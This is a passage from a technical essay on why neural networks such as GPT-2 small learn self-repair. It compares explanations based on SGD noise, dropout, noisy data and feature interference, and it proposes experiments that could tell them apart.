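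The result changes if the second component supplies only what the first leaves out. Let the primary component supply a fraction $q$ of the right answer, and let the backup supply a fraction $b$ of the remainder. The output is

$$q + (1-q)\,b = 1 - (1-q)(1-b)$$

This is the formula from Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup, except that $q$ and $b$ are now parameters that training can change. If the right answer is 1 and the label noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared gradient at any exact solution is

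$$4\left[(1-q)^2 + (1-b)^2\right]$$

When the primary works fully ($q = 1$), this equals 4 with no backup and 0 with a complete one. Noisy batches keep pushing $q$ slightly away from 1, and a complete backup prevents those errors from reaching the output. The drift rule from the identity network also applies here, with $1-q$ and $1-b$ in place of the two weights, so SGD would gradually strengthen the backup even though the loss is the same with or without it.

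This is the clearest way SGD noise could favour self-repair, but the calculation assumes much of what needs explaining, because the second component can already detect how much of the answer is missing and supply exactly that amount. In a real transformer, training would first have to build this ability, and the parameters involved would add gradient noise. The calculation also doesn't cover Adam.

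### Noisy data and SGD's bias act together

The dispute over self-repair treats the messiness of data and the inductive bias of training as rival explanations. In the identity task, they can't be separated. At an exact solution, the penalty is

$$\frac{\eta}{4|B|}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell\|^2$$

and every gradient in it is proportional to the label error $\varepsilon$. Halving the size of the errors cuts the penalty to a quarter. If the targets contain no errors, the penalty is zero at every exact solution, and SGD stays at whichever one it reaches. It also vanishes as the steps become very small or the batches very large, however noisy the targets are. The amount of label noise sets the strength of the push, and the way the noise is spread over the outputs sets its direction.

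Smith and colleagues similarly point out that, for SGD in general, adding the batch penalty doesn't change the global minima if a model can fit every training example perfectly. Finite steps can still affect the path to a solution, as Barrett and Dherin showed, but they no longer push the parameters from one perfect solution to another.

Text is rarely fully predictable, so a language model never reaches that state on new text. Suppose that only two tokens can come next. The gradient with respect to the difference between their logits is the predicted probability of one token, minus 1 if that token appears. If each appears half the time, even a perfect model receives a gradient of either 0.5 or −0.5 on every example, with an average square of 0.25. If one token appears 99% of the time, the average square is about 0.01. Ambiguous text therefore acts as label noise that varies by position,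 because some positions are much harder to predict than others.

This complicates both Tan's suggestion that self-repair helps models cope with messy data and Murfet's bet on a deeper inductive bias. If models trained on more ambiguous text repaired themselves more, the repair might help them predict that text, or the ambiguity might have strengthened a bias of SGD unrelated to prediction. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that varies the noise in the data and the noise in training separately.

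### When noise removes spare parts

Other results suggest that SGD works against redundancy. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) identified two states that a network trained with SGD cannot leave once it is exactly in them. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are also zero for most common types of neuron, so the neuron stays switched off. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical.

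SGD can also pull neurons into these states. Near such a state, the gradient noise shrinks in proportion to the neuron's distance from it, so the noise multiplies that distance by a random factor at each step. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the distance, and 50 of each leave less than a millionth.

In one dimension, Chen and colleagues show that this collapse occurs when

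$$L''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}D''(0) > 0$$

$L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at the collapsed state, and $D''(0)$ measures how quickly the gradient noise grows with distance from that state. $D$ is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The curvature is negative if making the neuron active would lower the loss, but with enough noise the neuron collapses anyway. A backup that improves predictions only slightly would be more vulnerable to collapse, because less noise is enough to outweigh its benefit.

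Chen and colleagues found signs that neurons in trained networks collapse to both states, either vanishing or becoming identical. Neurons that vanish clearly reduce redundancy. Identical neurons don't produce self-repair, though they may look like spare copies. If two identical neurons each contribute 1 to an output, removing one leaves the other contributing 1, because neurons in the same layer can't respond to each other. The total effect of the removal equals the direct effect, unless a later component responds. Backup name movers, by contrast, change their output when the primary heads are missing.

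Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove a stronger result for a simpler network. They study a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons in the limit of infinite width, trained with weight decay. At the end of training, the neurons' input weights and biases point in at most $2P - 1$ directions, where $P$ is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. All the neurons that share a direction together act like one neuron. Three points on a line allow three such divisions, counting the one with every point on the same side, so the infinitely many neurons act like at most five.

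Each remaining direction also gives a different pattern of active, inactive and borderline responses on the training data. Liang and colleagues call this non-redundancy, but the term refers to the features the network learns, not the number of neurons that carry them. Hundreds of neurons can still share one direction, and removing one of them might do little damage because each contributes only a little. But the network loses a second, slightly different way of doing the same job, which is closer to what a backup head provides.

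This result may not tell us much about transformers. For 1,000 data points in ten dimensions, the limit on the number of directions can be about $5 \times 10^{23}$, far more than the number of neurons in any real network. The proof also adds artificial noise to the updates and then lets it shrink to zero, while keeping weight decay. Collapse in this setting is therefore weak evidence about batch noise, because weight decay alone can favour a small number of active features.

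Portilheiro and colleagues also find a preference for inactive neurons, under Langevin dynamics with vanishingly weak weight decay. In some ReLU networks this preference becomes so strong that nearly all the probability ends up on networks that output zero, which they call heat death. They acknowledge that Langevin noise lacks the unevenness that matters in SGD, and the two-weight network shows how much this difference can change the outcome.

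### Solutions that are fragile to changed inputs

Depending on the network and the data, gradient descent can also favour solutions that are sensitive to small changes in their inputs. The usual measure of this is the robustness margin, the smallest change to any training input that would alter the network's answer. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reviews earlier work on the subject. Frei and colleagues, and Melamed and colleagues, found settings where gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, leads to solutions with a smaller margin than necessary. Min and Vidal found the opposite for shallow networks with a particular type of neuron and clustered data.

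Even when training converges to the best margin, it may take too long to get close. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with two ReLU neurons that has to separate the points −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, as far as possible from both points, but for almost every initialization the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million.

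These results are about changed inputs, not removed components, and the gradient descent in them uses all the data at every step, so there is no batch noise. The two-neuron network also shows that robustness to changed inputs doesn't guarantee robustness to removed components. In its most input-robust solution, one neuron responds only to the point 1 and the other only to −1. If either neuron is removed, the network outputs zero at that neuron's point, because the other neuron doesn't respond there.

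## How backups and opposing components form during training

A trained network may contain a backup or an opposing component because training favours networks that have one, or because the component lowered the loss at an earlier stage and nothing removed it afterwards. The Bayesian argument leaves out the second possibility, because the posterior doesn't depend on the order in which a network learns things. To explain self-repair by its history, we need to find out how each component affected the loss when it formed.

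### Dropout

Dropout is the most direct explanation, because it damages the network during training. Suppose one component supplies the right answer and dropout switches it off on 10% of the training examples. Without a backup, the network fails on all of those examples. If a later component can detect that the answer is missing and supply it, the network fails only when dropout switches off both, on 1% of the examples. The backup lowers the training loss, so gradient descent can build it, although it is rarely needed once training ends and dropout stops.

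Dropout also favours spreading a job over components that work side by side. Suppose two heads contribute $a$ and $b$ to an output that should be 1. Dropout removes each with probability $p$ and scales up the survivors so that the average stays the same. The expected squared error is

$$(a+b-1)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,(a^2+b^2)$$

When $p$ is 0.1, this equals 0.11 if one head makes the whole contribution and 0.056 if two heads each make half of it. The gradient noise of ordinary SGD, by contrast, is the same for both arrangements.

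Models can learn self-repair without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found it in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a technique that skips whole layers at random. They concluded that this disproved a suggestion by Wang and colleagues, who had found backup heads in GPT-2 small and proposed dropout as the cause. But dropout may still have helped form or strengthen those heads, even if it isn't necessary for self-repair. The two models differ in size and in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate dropout's effect. That effect may be modest, since standard dropout in a transformer mostly zeroes individual numbers rather than whole heads.

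### Could training break its own components?

Instead of dropout, McGrath and colleagues suggested the "natural dropout" described earlier, in which gradient descent itself occasionally breaks a component. Gradient descent updates a single network rather than selecting the most robust of several, so any advantage of having a backup must act through that network's gradients.

The earlier formula for a dormant backup shows how this could work. With the primary at strength $q$ and the backup at strength $b$, the error is $(1-q)(1-b)$, so the backup receives no gradient while the primary works fully. If an update damages the primary, both components receive a gradient and improve together. With squared error and very small steps, the quantity

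$$(1-b)^2 - (1-q)^2$$

stays constant during the recovery. Suppose there is no backup at first and the primary loses half its strength. By the time the error is back to zero, the primary has recovered fully and $b$ has risen to 0.13. If the primary loses 90% of its strength, $b$ rises to 0.56, but if it loses only 10%, $b$ rises to just 0.005.

Small breaks can add up, because each one lowers $(1-b)^2$ by the square of the damage. After 75 breaks of 10%, the backup could supply half of a missing answer. But weight decay shrinks the backup between breaks. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 23,000 steps, so breaks must recur often enough to build the backup faster than it decays. As before, the calculation assumes that the backup can detect the gap.

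If the conjecture is correct, single components should fail temporarily during ordinary training, with their contributions dropping sharply and then recovering. Their backups should strengthen during these failures and keep some of the gain. The components with the strongest backups at the end of training should also be those that failed most often or most severely. McGrath and colleagues did not measure any of this and say that the idea needs further research. GPT-2 small would be a demanding test because its name movers have backups, while the S-inhibition heads that guide them seem to have much less protection, so the name movers would presumably have had to fail more often.

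Backups may form without any damage during training. A head that works on most prompts but fails on some leaves the same kind of gap as a damaged head, and a later component that fills the gap lowers the ordinary loss.

### Heads that learn together and then separate

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) observed opposing components forming as they trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sequences. Each token in these sequences depends on the previous 12, which are divided into three groups of four. The nearest group has 1.7 times as much influence as the middle one, which has 1.7 times as much as the furthest. The model has three heads, enough for one per group.

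At first the heads spread their attention evenly over all positions. By step 60, all three attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. When the researchers initialized the heads of a simplified version identically, the model learned only the first pattern. Identical heads receive identical gradients, like the collapsed neurons that Chen and colleagues described.

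To explain these stages, Yüksel and colleagues analysed a simpler problem in which each group is a single position. Each head has an attention pattern, which determines where it reads, and a value matrix, which determines what it writes. The model has to apply a different matrix to the token at each position, $A_1$ at the first, $A_2$ at the second, and so on. The analysis uses the continuous version of gradient descent on the loss averaged over all possible data, so it has no batch noise or finite steps.

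The researchers proved that heads which start out identical, with a slight lean towards the first position, end up attending only to that position. With three heads, each supplies a third of $A_1$. Heads that start out nearly identical stay close to this path for a limited time, and they stay close for longer if they start out more alike. During this time, three heads do what one head could do alone.

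One head then begins to separate from the others. Its value matrix starts to learn $A_2$ while most of its attention is still on the first position, so it applies the matrix meant for the second token to the first one. This adds an unwanted term to the output, and the remaining heads learn to cancel it. If they adjust quickly, the value matrix of each is

$$V = \frac{1}{h-1}\left(A_1 - a\,V'\right)$$

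where $h$ is the number of heads, $V'$ is the value matrix of the departing head, and $a$ is the share of its attention that is still on the first position.

Suppose $V'$ has become exactly $A_2$, and the head puts 40% of its attention on the first token and 60% on the second. The unwanted term is then 0.4 times $A_2$ applied to the first token. Each of the other two heads learns $-0.2$ times $A_2$ alongside its share of $A_1$, and together they cancel the term. When the attention on the first token, $a$, falls to 10%, each head's opposing term shrinks to $-0.05$ times $A_2$, and it disappears when $a$ reaches zero. By then, each of these two heads has taken on half of $A_1$ instead of a third.

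Yüksel and colleagues saw the same sequence in a transformer trained on the original task without dropout, normalisation or MLP layers. As the second head learned the second pattern, the value matrices of the first and third heads became negatively aligned with that pattern's feature. When the third head learned the third pattern, the first head's value matrix became negatively aligned with that pattern's feature too. The researchers describe the match with their theory as qualitative because the two settings differ in loss, architecture and timing.

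The researchers trained this transformer with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The stages also appeared with plain SGD, without weight decay, and with fresh data at every step, although for those runs they report the stages but not the opposition. Since the theory includes no noise, opposing components can arise simply because they lower the loss at that point in training, without dropout or the uneven gradient noise that produced opposition in Arditi and colleagues' network.

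### From temporary opposition to counterweights

Opposition of this kind doesn't by itself produce self-repair. The heads are in the same layer, so none receives another's output, and the cancellation is built into their weights. In the example, removing the departing head would leave the other two still subtracting 0.4 times $A_2$ from an output that no longer contains it. The output would change by exactly the removed head's direct effect, so self-repair would be zero. Yüksel and colleagues did not test this.

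The same pressure could plausibly produce a true opposing component in a later layer. If an early head writes something useless to the residual stream, the gradient pushes any later component that can read it to subtract it. Yüksel and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and saw similar stages, but they report only the models' loss and predictions, which don't show whether the second layer opposed the first.

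It is also unclear why the opposition would last. The simplified problem has equally good solutions in which the opposition is permanent. In one, the departing head divides its attention equally between the two positions and writes $2A_2$, while the other two heads each subtract half of $A_2$ at the first position. This cancels the unwanted term exactly, so the predictions are perfect.

Yüksel and colleagues prove that training moves away from these solutions until the departing head attends only to the second position. Their proof assumes that the head starts with a slight preference for the second pattern, doesn't return to the first position, and pays at least a little attention to some third position. How fast this happens depends on the attention to those other positions, which is shrinking. If that attention were exactly zero, this mechanism would be absent and the opposition could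 stay.

If the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in fully trained models began as temporary corrections, they may have persisted because training ended before they faded, or because the heads they oppose serve so many purposes that training couldn't remove the unwanted term from their output. The opposition may also have become useful in its own right, as with the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small. If unfinished training were the reason, the counterweights should weaken relative to the signals they oppose as training continues.

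### Several induction heads where one would do

The heads in the artificial task separate because there are other patterns to learn. According to the same theory, heads that haven't yet moved to their own pattern stay on the most important one, so a model with more heads than useful patterns would keep several heads on that same pattern. Too little data can have a similar effect. When Yüksel and colleagues trained a three-head model on only 600 sequences, it concentrated its attention on the first two patterns.

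Induction heads show that models can keep such duplicates. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer whose training can be described by 19 numbers, three of which together form a complete induction head. The loss falls as these three grow. Training only these three follows a very similar course, if anything slightly faster, so in this model an induction head can form without changes to the other parameters.

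A small transformer may form several induction heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues switched on the second-layer heads one at a time, beginning with the strongest induction head. The loss fell with each head they added, even when they left the strongest one off throughout.

The usual training loss explains why extra heads can be useful. If only two tokens are possible and the right one leads by a margin of $M$ logits, the loss is

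$$\log(1 + e^{-M})$$

One head that adds 3 to the margin brings the loss to about 0.049. A second head that adds another 3 brings it to 0.0025, and a third to 0.0001. The loss never reaches zero, so each further head still lowers it, though by less each time. Gradient descent therefore favors keeping these heads even though they are redundant.

Removing one of the three heads lowers the margin by the full 3 logits, because heads in the same layer can't respond to each other. The loss rises only from 0.0001 to 0.0025, which may look like self-repair even though the other two don't compensate. This kind of learning could explain why GPT-2 small has several heads that can copy a name, but not why some of them copy less when an earlier head has already copied it.

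### Self-repair during fine-tuning

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained the finished GPT-2 small further on 6,360 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The average margin for the right name rose from 3.55 logits to 11.56 after three passes through the sentences, and to 26.83 after 100. The self-repair of head 9.9, one of the three name movers, grew roughly linearly with training until what they call a phase shift.

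They hypothesize that dropout, together with the general strengthening of the heads that do the task, increases the number of backup heads, but they report no training run without dropout.

The growth in self-repair may not reflect new redundancy. The study measures self-repair in logits, and the name movers' own contributions also grew considerably. If the model always restores 60% of what a head contributed, then raising the head's direct effect from 1 to 5 raises its self-repair from 0.6 to 3, although the model is no better protected. Consistent with this, removing groups of heads from the original circuit changed the margin much more after fine-tuning than before. Self-repair as a share of the direct effect would better measure whether protection had improved.

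The changes in the backup heads are also ambiguous. After three passes, the backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. Fine-tuning had turned a backup into a primary component, as expected when every head that can copy the name helps lower the loss. Heads new to the circuit contributed 2.2 logits of its margin after three passes, but only 0.41 of 26.65 after 100, so most of the improvement came from heads that already did the task. There could still be more backups than before, because a backup contributes little while the primary heads work.

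Chhabra and colleagues found that the negative name movers, the heads that lower the score of the correct name, became stronger even over long training. This counts against the idea that these heads are leftovers from an unfinished stage of learning.

However, it doesn't show that fine-tuning strengthened the heads' own weights. A copy-suppression head lowers whatever the earlier layers predict, so stronger name movers would make the head respond more strongly even if its weights stayed the same. A second experiment fits this reading. Chhabra and colleagues trained the model to give the wrong answer, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark", and after five passes the average margin was −11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers had switched to suppressing it.

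A third experiment bears on natural dropout because it broke the name movers through training. Chhabra and colleagues replaced the last name in each sentence with a random one that hadn't appeared before. The name movers lost their ability to copy the right name, and the backup and negative name movers deteriorated too. Further training on the correct sentences restored the original mechanisms and made them stronger than before.

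The damage here came from deliberately wrong targets, so the experiment doesn't show how often components break in normal training. It does show a difficulty for the conjecture, because heads that copy the same name affect the output in similar ways, and an update that weakens one may weaken the others. Natural dropout could favor a backup only if it usually damages the primary head and leaves the backup intact.

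## How noise in the data and inside the network could call for self-correction

An undamaged head can still fail on some prompts, for instance when a misspelled name leaves it with nothing to copy. If ordinary text causes many such failures, the network could learn self-repair because compensating for them improves its predictions, even without dropout, broken components or a preference for degenerate solutions.

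### From grokking to messy data

Tan arrived at his version of this idea by thinking about grokking. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 31, 20 + 15 = 4. The network trains on some of the possible sums and is tested on the rest. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks that got every training sum right after about 100 passes through the data but took at least 1,200 passes to get 95% of the test sums right. Between those points, a general method replaces memorised answers, and weight decay shrinks parts that the general method doesn't need.

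Tan therefore expected networks trained on clean tasks to end up without spare components. Language models do have them, and language is messy, so he inferred that self-repair is a response to the messiness. Experiments support the late generalisation and the role of weight decay in it. The claim that weight decay leaves nothing spare is a conjecture, and so is the step to language models, because they differ from grokking networks in many ways besides their data.

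### What a network keeps after learning a clean task

Networks solve modular addition by turning numbers into angles. For a prime modulus $p$, a network can use a frequency $k$ to give each candidate answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

This equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other, so a single frequency is enough in principle. With $p = 23$, though, the best wrong answer scores 0.963. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, so adding up several frequencies separates the right answer from the rest much better. With all 11 possible frequencies, the right answer scores 11 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

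Trained networks use several frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 512 neurons trained on this task. Each neuron settled on one frequency, the neurons together covered all 11, and no neuron dominated. The paper calls this majority voting. It also reports tests on hand-built networks with 128 neurons, where the loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.03 with four and to less than $10^{-14}$ with all 11. Extra frequencies therefore lower the loss even when the data has no noise.

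He and colleagues trained the 512-neuron network on every possible sum, which left no unseen sums for it to generalise to. In a separate run that did show grokking, weight decay removed stray frequencies within each neuron. This cleaned up each neuron's contribution to the answer, which is different from removing duplicate neurons.

Other networks show similar patterns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that 1,024 neurons trained on a generalised version of the task covered all frequencies about equally. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another with the same weights, used a small set of frequencies.

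The number of frequencies depends on the architecture. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that simple networks with one hidden layer use every frequency, while deeper networks and those that learn their own representation of the inputs use only a handful. In these networks, the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. By their theorem, for a modulus of 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of 5,000, nine are enough. McCracken and colleagues rarely found networks with a single frequency.

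Sager and colleagues' results partly support Tan. They used the size of each neuron's outgoing weights to estimate how many of the 256 neurons in a layer took part in the computation. Nearly all took part when the network had just fitted the training sums, but only about 150 to 170 did by the time it generalised. In the end, 84 neurons had almost no outgoing weight.

Even so, the network kept a lot of redundancy. With the two strongest of its 15 frequencies removed, it still got 83% of the new sums right. When Sager and colleagues removed neurons one by one, starting with the least important, they could remove 191 before accuracy fell below 90%. That is over 100 more than the number of neurons that were nearly unused. But the redundancy was uneven. When they started with the most important neurons, accuracy fell below 50% after only 23 were removed.

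The amount of redundancy also depends on the training method. Sager and colleagues trained the same network on the same data but rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron. This raised the number of neurons taking part from about 154 to 254 and lowered test accuracy by about two percentage points. They explain that a neuron falls out of use when its gradient is small compared with weight decay. In their standard setup, Adam rescales the gradient and the decay together, which lets decay dominate in neurons with small gradients, whereas AdamW applies the decay separately. In a small language model with 30 million parameters, 24% of the MLP neurons ended up nearly unused with Adam, but only 0.9% with AdamW. A difference in redundancy between grokking networks and language models could therefore come from the optimiser instead of the data.

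So clean data does not by itself remove redundancy, and this part of Tan's premise is wrong. It is less clear whether such networks compensate for damage. Neurons that contribute to the answer in the same layer can't respond when one of them fails. McCracken and colleagues suggest that deeper networks learn error-correcting codes, because second-layer neurons repeat the first layer's computation and increase the correct answer's margin over the others. Deeper networks also reach a lower loss with fewer frequencies. These findings show that the extra layer improves the intact computation, but not that it compensates when a first-layer neuron fails. Tan could still be right that messy data makes later components respond to missing signals.

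### Independent and shared errors

Voting reduces error only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose a network averages $n$ estimates of the same quantity, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If each estimate is typically off by 1 and the errors are independent, the average of nine is typically off by 0.33. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the average is typically off by 0.58, and adding more estimates cannot bring that below 0.5.

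Modular addition shows both cases. Besides its frequency, each neuron has a phase, which shifts its wave along the number line. A neuron's output contains the correct score plus unwanted terms that depend on its phase. If the phases are random and independent, the unwanted terms point in different directions and cancel. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the network then gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

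To test what happens when the phases are too similar, He and colleagues restricted them to a fifth of the full circle in a hand-built network with 128 neurons. The loss rose from almost zero to 4.82. Guessing evenly among the 23 answers would give a loss of about 3.1, so the shared errors made the network worse than guessing.

Some errors remain even with perfectly spread phases. In the version of the network that He and colleagues analysed, each neuron squares its input, which gives false support to twice each of the two numbers being added. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, 6 and 16 each get half as much support as the right answer, 11, so the network still answers correctly. Adding more neurons can't remove this false support, because the whole network produces it in the same way.

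The name movers in GPT-2 small have the same weakness. They all depend on a signal from the S-inhibition heads about which name to avoid, so an error in that signal can cause errors in every name mover at once, including the backups.

### Four sources of noise

"Messy data" covers several problems that would reward different kinds of computation. Inputs can be corrupt, as in "Mary and Jhon went to the store; John gave a drink to". A head that detects repeated names may miss the match between "Jhon" and "John". A model that also uses other cues can still predict "Mary", so corrupt inputs reward a computation that works without one of its usual signals. But models don't always need corrupt inputs to learn such a computation, since Garg and Beck's transformers learned to tolerate missing numbers after training only on clean sequences.

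Labels can be wrong. If a web page calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a model that predicts "Canberra" has made no internal mistake for a later layer to correct. The model can lower its expected loss only by giving "Sydney" an appropriate probability. Label errors also contribute separately to the SGD bias described earlier.

Text can also have several valid continuations. After "She poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. As with wrong labels, the best prediction is less than certain, although more context may show which word comes next.

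Uncertain targets could explain why a backup head adds little when an earlier head has already raised the expected token's logit. Suppose two tokens are possible and the expected one appears 99% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the margin between their logits is $\log 99$, or about 4.6. If two heads each detect the pattern on some prompts, each should add 4.6 when only it does. On prompts where both detect it, they would add 9.2 together, which raises the average loss from 0.056 to 0.092. A later head that adds only what is missing keeps the margin at 4.6 on all these prompts. If an experimenter removes the earlier head, the later one adds the full 4.6, as a backup head would.

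On perfectly predictable text, a larger margin never raises the loss, so there would be no such pressure on the later head to limit its output. This is only a calculation, and a counterweight that limits the total could have the same effect. But the calculation shows how unpredictable text could favour self-repair even when no input is corrupt and no head is damaged.

The fourth source is interference between features inside the network, which can occur even when the data contain no errors or ambiguity.

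### Interference between features

A network in superposition has more features than dimensions and stores each feature as a direction. Only as many directions as there are dimensions can be at right angles to each other. The others overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature.

Suppose a network stores 10,000 features in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and 10 of them are active with a value of 1. The overlap between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. Reading any feature therefore gives its true value plus an error of about

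$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{1000}} = 0.1$$

This error is small compared with the signal of 1, but it affects all 10,000 features. If the next layer writes all these slightly wrong values back in new random directions, the errors combine and the next reading is off by about 0.35. After another such layer, the error is about 1.15, which is larger than the signal.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 at each layer prevents this build-up, because an error of 0.1 almost never changes the result. Only about 3 in 1,000 inputs would have any wrong features after rounding, and the next layer would start again with an error of 0.1. Real features aren't all 0 or 1, and trained directions aren't random, but any network that computes with many overlapping features has to keep errors from accumulating.

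A reader commenting on *Simple versus Short* generalizes this and conjectures that training produces many short programs that run in superposition and interfere with each other, so they constantly have to fix their data. Wider networks would run more of these programs, and deeper networks would run longer ones.

This kind of error correction doesn't require a backup. In the example, it restores a feature that has dropped from 1 to 0.7, but if the feature's only source is removed, the value drops to 0 and stays there. If two heads each write the feature with a strength of 1, the corrected value is 1 whether both heads work or only one does. Interference can therefore explain why later layers correct signals that are too weak or too strong, but self-repair after a source is completely removed requires another source of the signal.

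### Networks trained to resist internal noise

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, directly studied how requiring noise tolerance changes the solution. Their network receives a number and has to output it after a delay. Many networks can do this perfectly, so they compared the ones that are best under a penalty on large weights, high activity or sensitivity to noise.

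When only weights are costly, the best network holds the number in one persistent pattern of activity. When activity is costly, it stays nearly silent and then amplifies the number just in time for the output, by passing it through a long chain of patterns. The chain amplifies noise as well, which makes this solution fragile. Qian and Pehlevan prove that for their linear network

$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2$$

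where $E_x$ is the total activity, $E_q$ is the sensitivity to noise, and $\tau$ is the delay. With a delay of 10, a network with an activity of 10 must have a sensitivity of at least 10. If its activity falls to 1, its sensitivity must be at least 100. Nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off, although the exact bound does not apply to them.

Penalizing sensitivity to noise produced networks that stayed active throughout the delay. In a model of mouse motor cortex, networks needed noise during training to keep a stable memory when the signal to respond came late or never came. Noise inside a network can therefore change which solution is best even when the inputs and targets are clean, as they were here.

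Qian and Pehlevan did not delete any neurons, and in their linear network, tolerating noise doesn't imply tolerating deletion. The persistent pattern could occupy one neuron or be spread evenly over 100, with the same weight penalty, activity and noise sensitivity. Deleting the single neuron would destroy the memory, while deleting one of the 100 would lower the output by about 10% after a delay of 10. Spreading the memory out doesn't reduce the noise because each neuron carries only a tenth of the signal but as much noise as before. Averaging copies helps only if each copy is about as strong as the original, which takes more activity.

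Noise that switches neurons off has a different effect. In Sager and colleagues' network, dropout spread the computation over more neurons.

### Data noise never deletes a head

The main objection to Tan's explanation is that noisy data doesn't disrupt a network the way an ablation does. A misspelling or an ambiguous sentence never removes a head's output while every earlier part of the model works normally. If training never includes that situation, it can't directly reward a model for handling it well.

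A defender of the explanation can reply that later components respond to the residual stream, not to the cause of a missing signal. If the stream lacks the usual support for "Mary", a later head receives much the same input whether an earlier head missed the name or an experimenter removed that head. A mechanism that training built for weak signals could then also respond to an ablation. The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this reply, since they already respond to a partly weakened signal. Resample ablation also replaces a head's output with one that the head produces on other text.

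The reply applies only to components that respond to the missing signal itself. A component that detects unusual spellings and then uses other cues would help with corrupt text, but not when an experimenter removes an attention head on a clean prompt.

Errors that all the heads share weaken the explanation further. The backup name movers copy the same name from the same place as the primary ones, so a misspelled or missing name would affect them all. They would be more useful against errors that differ between heads, which interference can cause because each head reads the stream through its own weights and picks up a different mix of unwanted features. Of the four sources, interference therefore gives the best reason to keep several heads that copy the same name.

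Interference might also explain why the larger Pythia models repair less. If the number of active features stays the same, they overlap less in a wider stream, which leaves fewer errors to correct. But larger models may also represent more features at once, in which case their interference might not be lower.

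## Which experiments could separate the explanations

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train networks that differ in only one respect and measure how much self-repair each learns. Comparing existing models can't settle the question, because a larger Pythia model differs from a smaller one in width, depth and interference.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each explanation predicts self-repair will change for networks with equal loss. These predictions follow from the mechanisms described so far, but the researchers who proposed the explanations have mostly not stated the predictions in this form.

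| Change | Degeneracy | SGD noise | Data noise | Natural dropout | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier data | Little change | Stronger effect | More repair | Slightly more repair | More counterweights, if they limit confidence |
| Larger steps or smaller batches | No change | Stronger effect | No change | More repair | No change |
| Full-batch training | No change | Little or no effect | No change | Less repair | No change |
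| More weight decay | Small change | Less opposition | Useful backups remain | Less repair | Less opposition |
| Dropout | More repair | More repair | More repair | More repair | More repair |
| More data, same number of steps | Slowly more repair | Stronger effect, if the network could memorise the smaller set | More repair, if the network could memorise the smaller set | No change | No change |
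| Normalisation frozen, or residual connections removed | Backups remain | Backups remain | Backups remain | Backups remain | Much less repair |

For SGD noise, the table mostly gives the strength of the effect, because its direction depends on how the components combine. SGD can strengthen a backup that fills a gap, but it can also remove needless opposition or make spare neurons collapse. If repair clearly fell with smaller batches, that would therefore be as good evidence that SGD noise affects it as a clear rise would be.

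Some changes to training can't separate certain explanations. Dropout should increase repair under any of them, so it is mainly useful for checking that a network can learn repair and that the measurements can detect it. Noisier data can increase repair through the data itself or through SGD noise. Changing the batch size separates those two explanations, but it can't separate SGD noise from natural dropout, because noisier updates also break components more often.

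The entries for degeneracy describe the Bayesian posterior, which doesn't depend on step size or batch size. If SGD reaches degenerate regions only because its noise helps it explore, full-batch training would also weaken the preference for those regions, and the result would look like an effect of SGD noise. Varying the amount of data is another test. If two solutions have equal loss and their learning coefficients differ by 1/4, a hundredfold increase in data multiplies the posterior odds in favor of the one with the smaller coefficient by only $100^{1/4}$, or about 3.2.

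Researchers can freeze normalisation in a finished network, but they have to train a new network to remove the residual connections, and it may learn a different solution. A fall in repair without residual connections would therefore be weaker evidence for the by-product view than a fall with normalisation frozen.

### How to measure the repair

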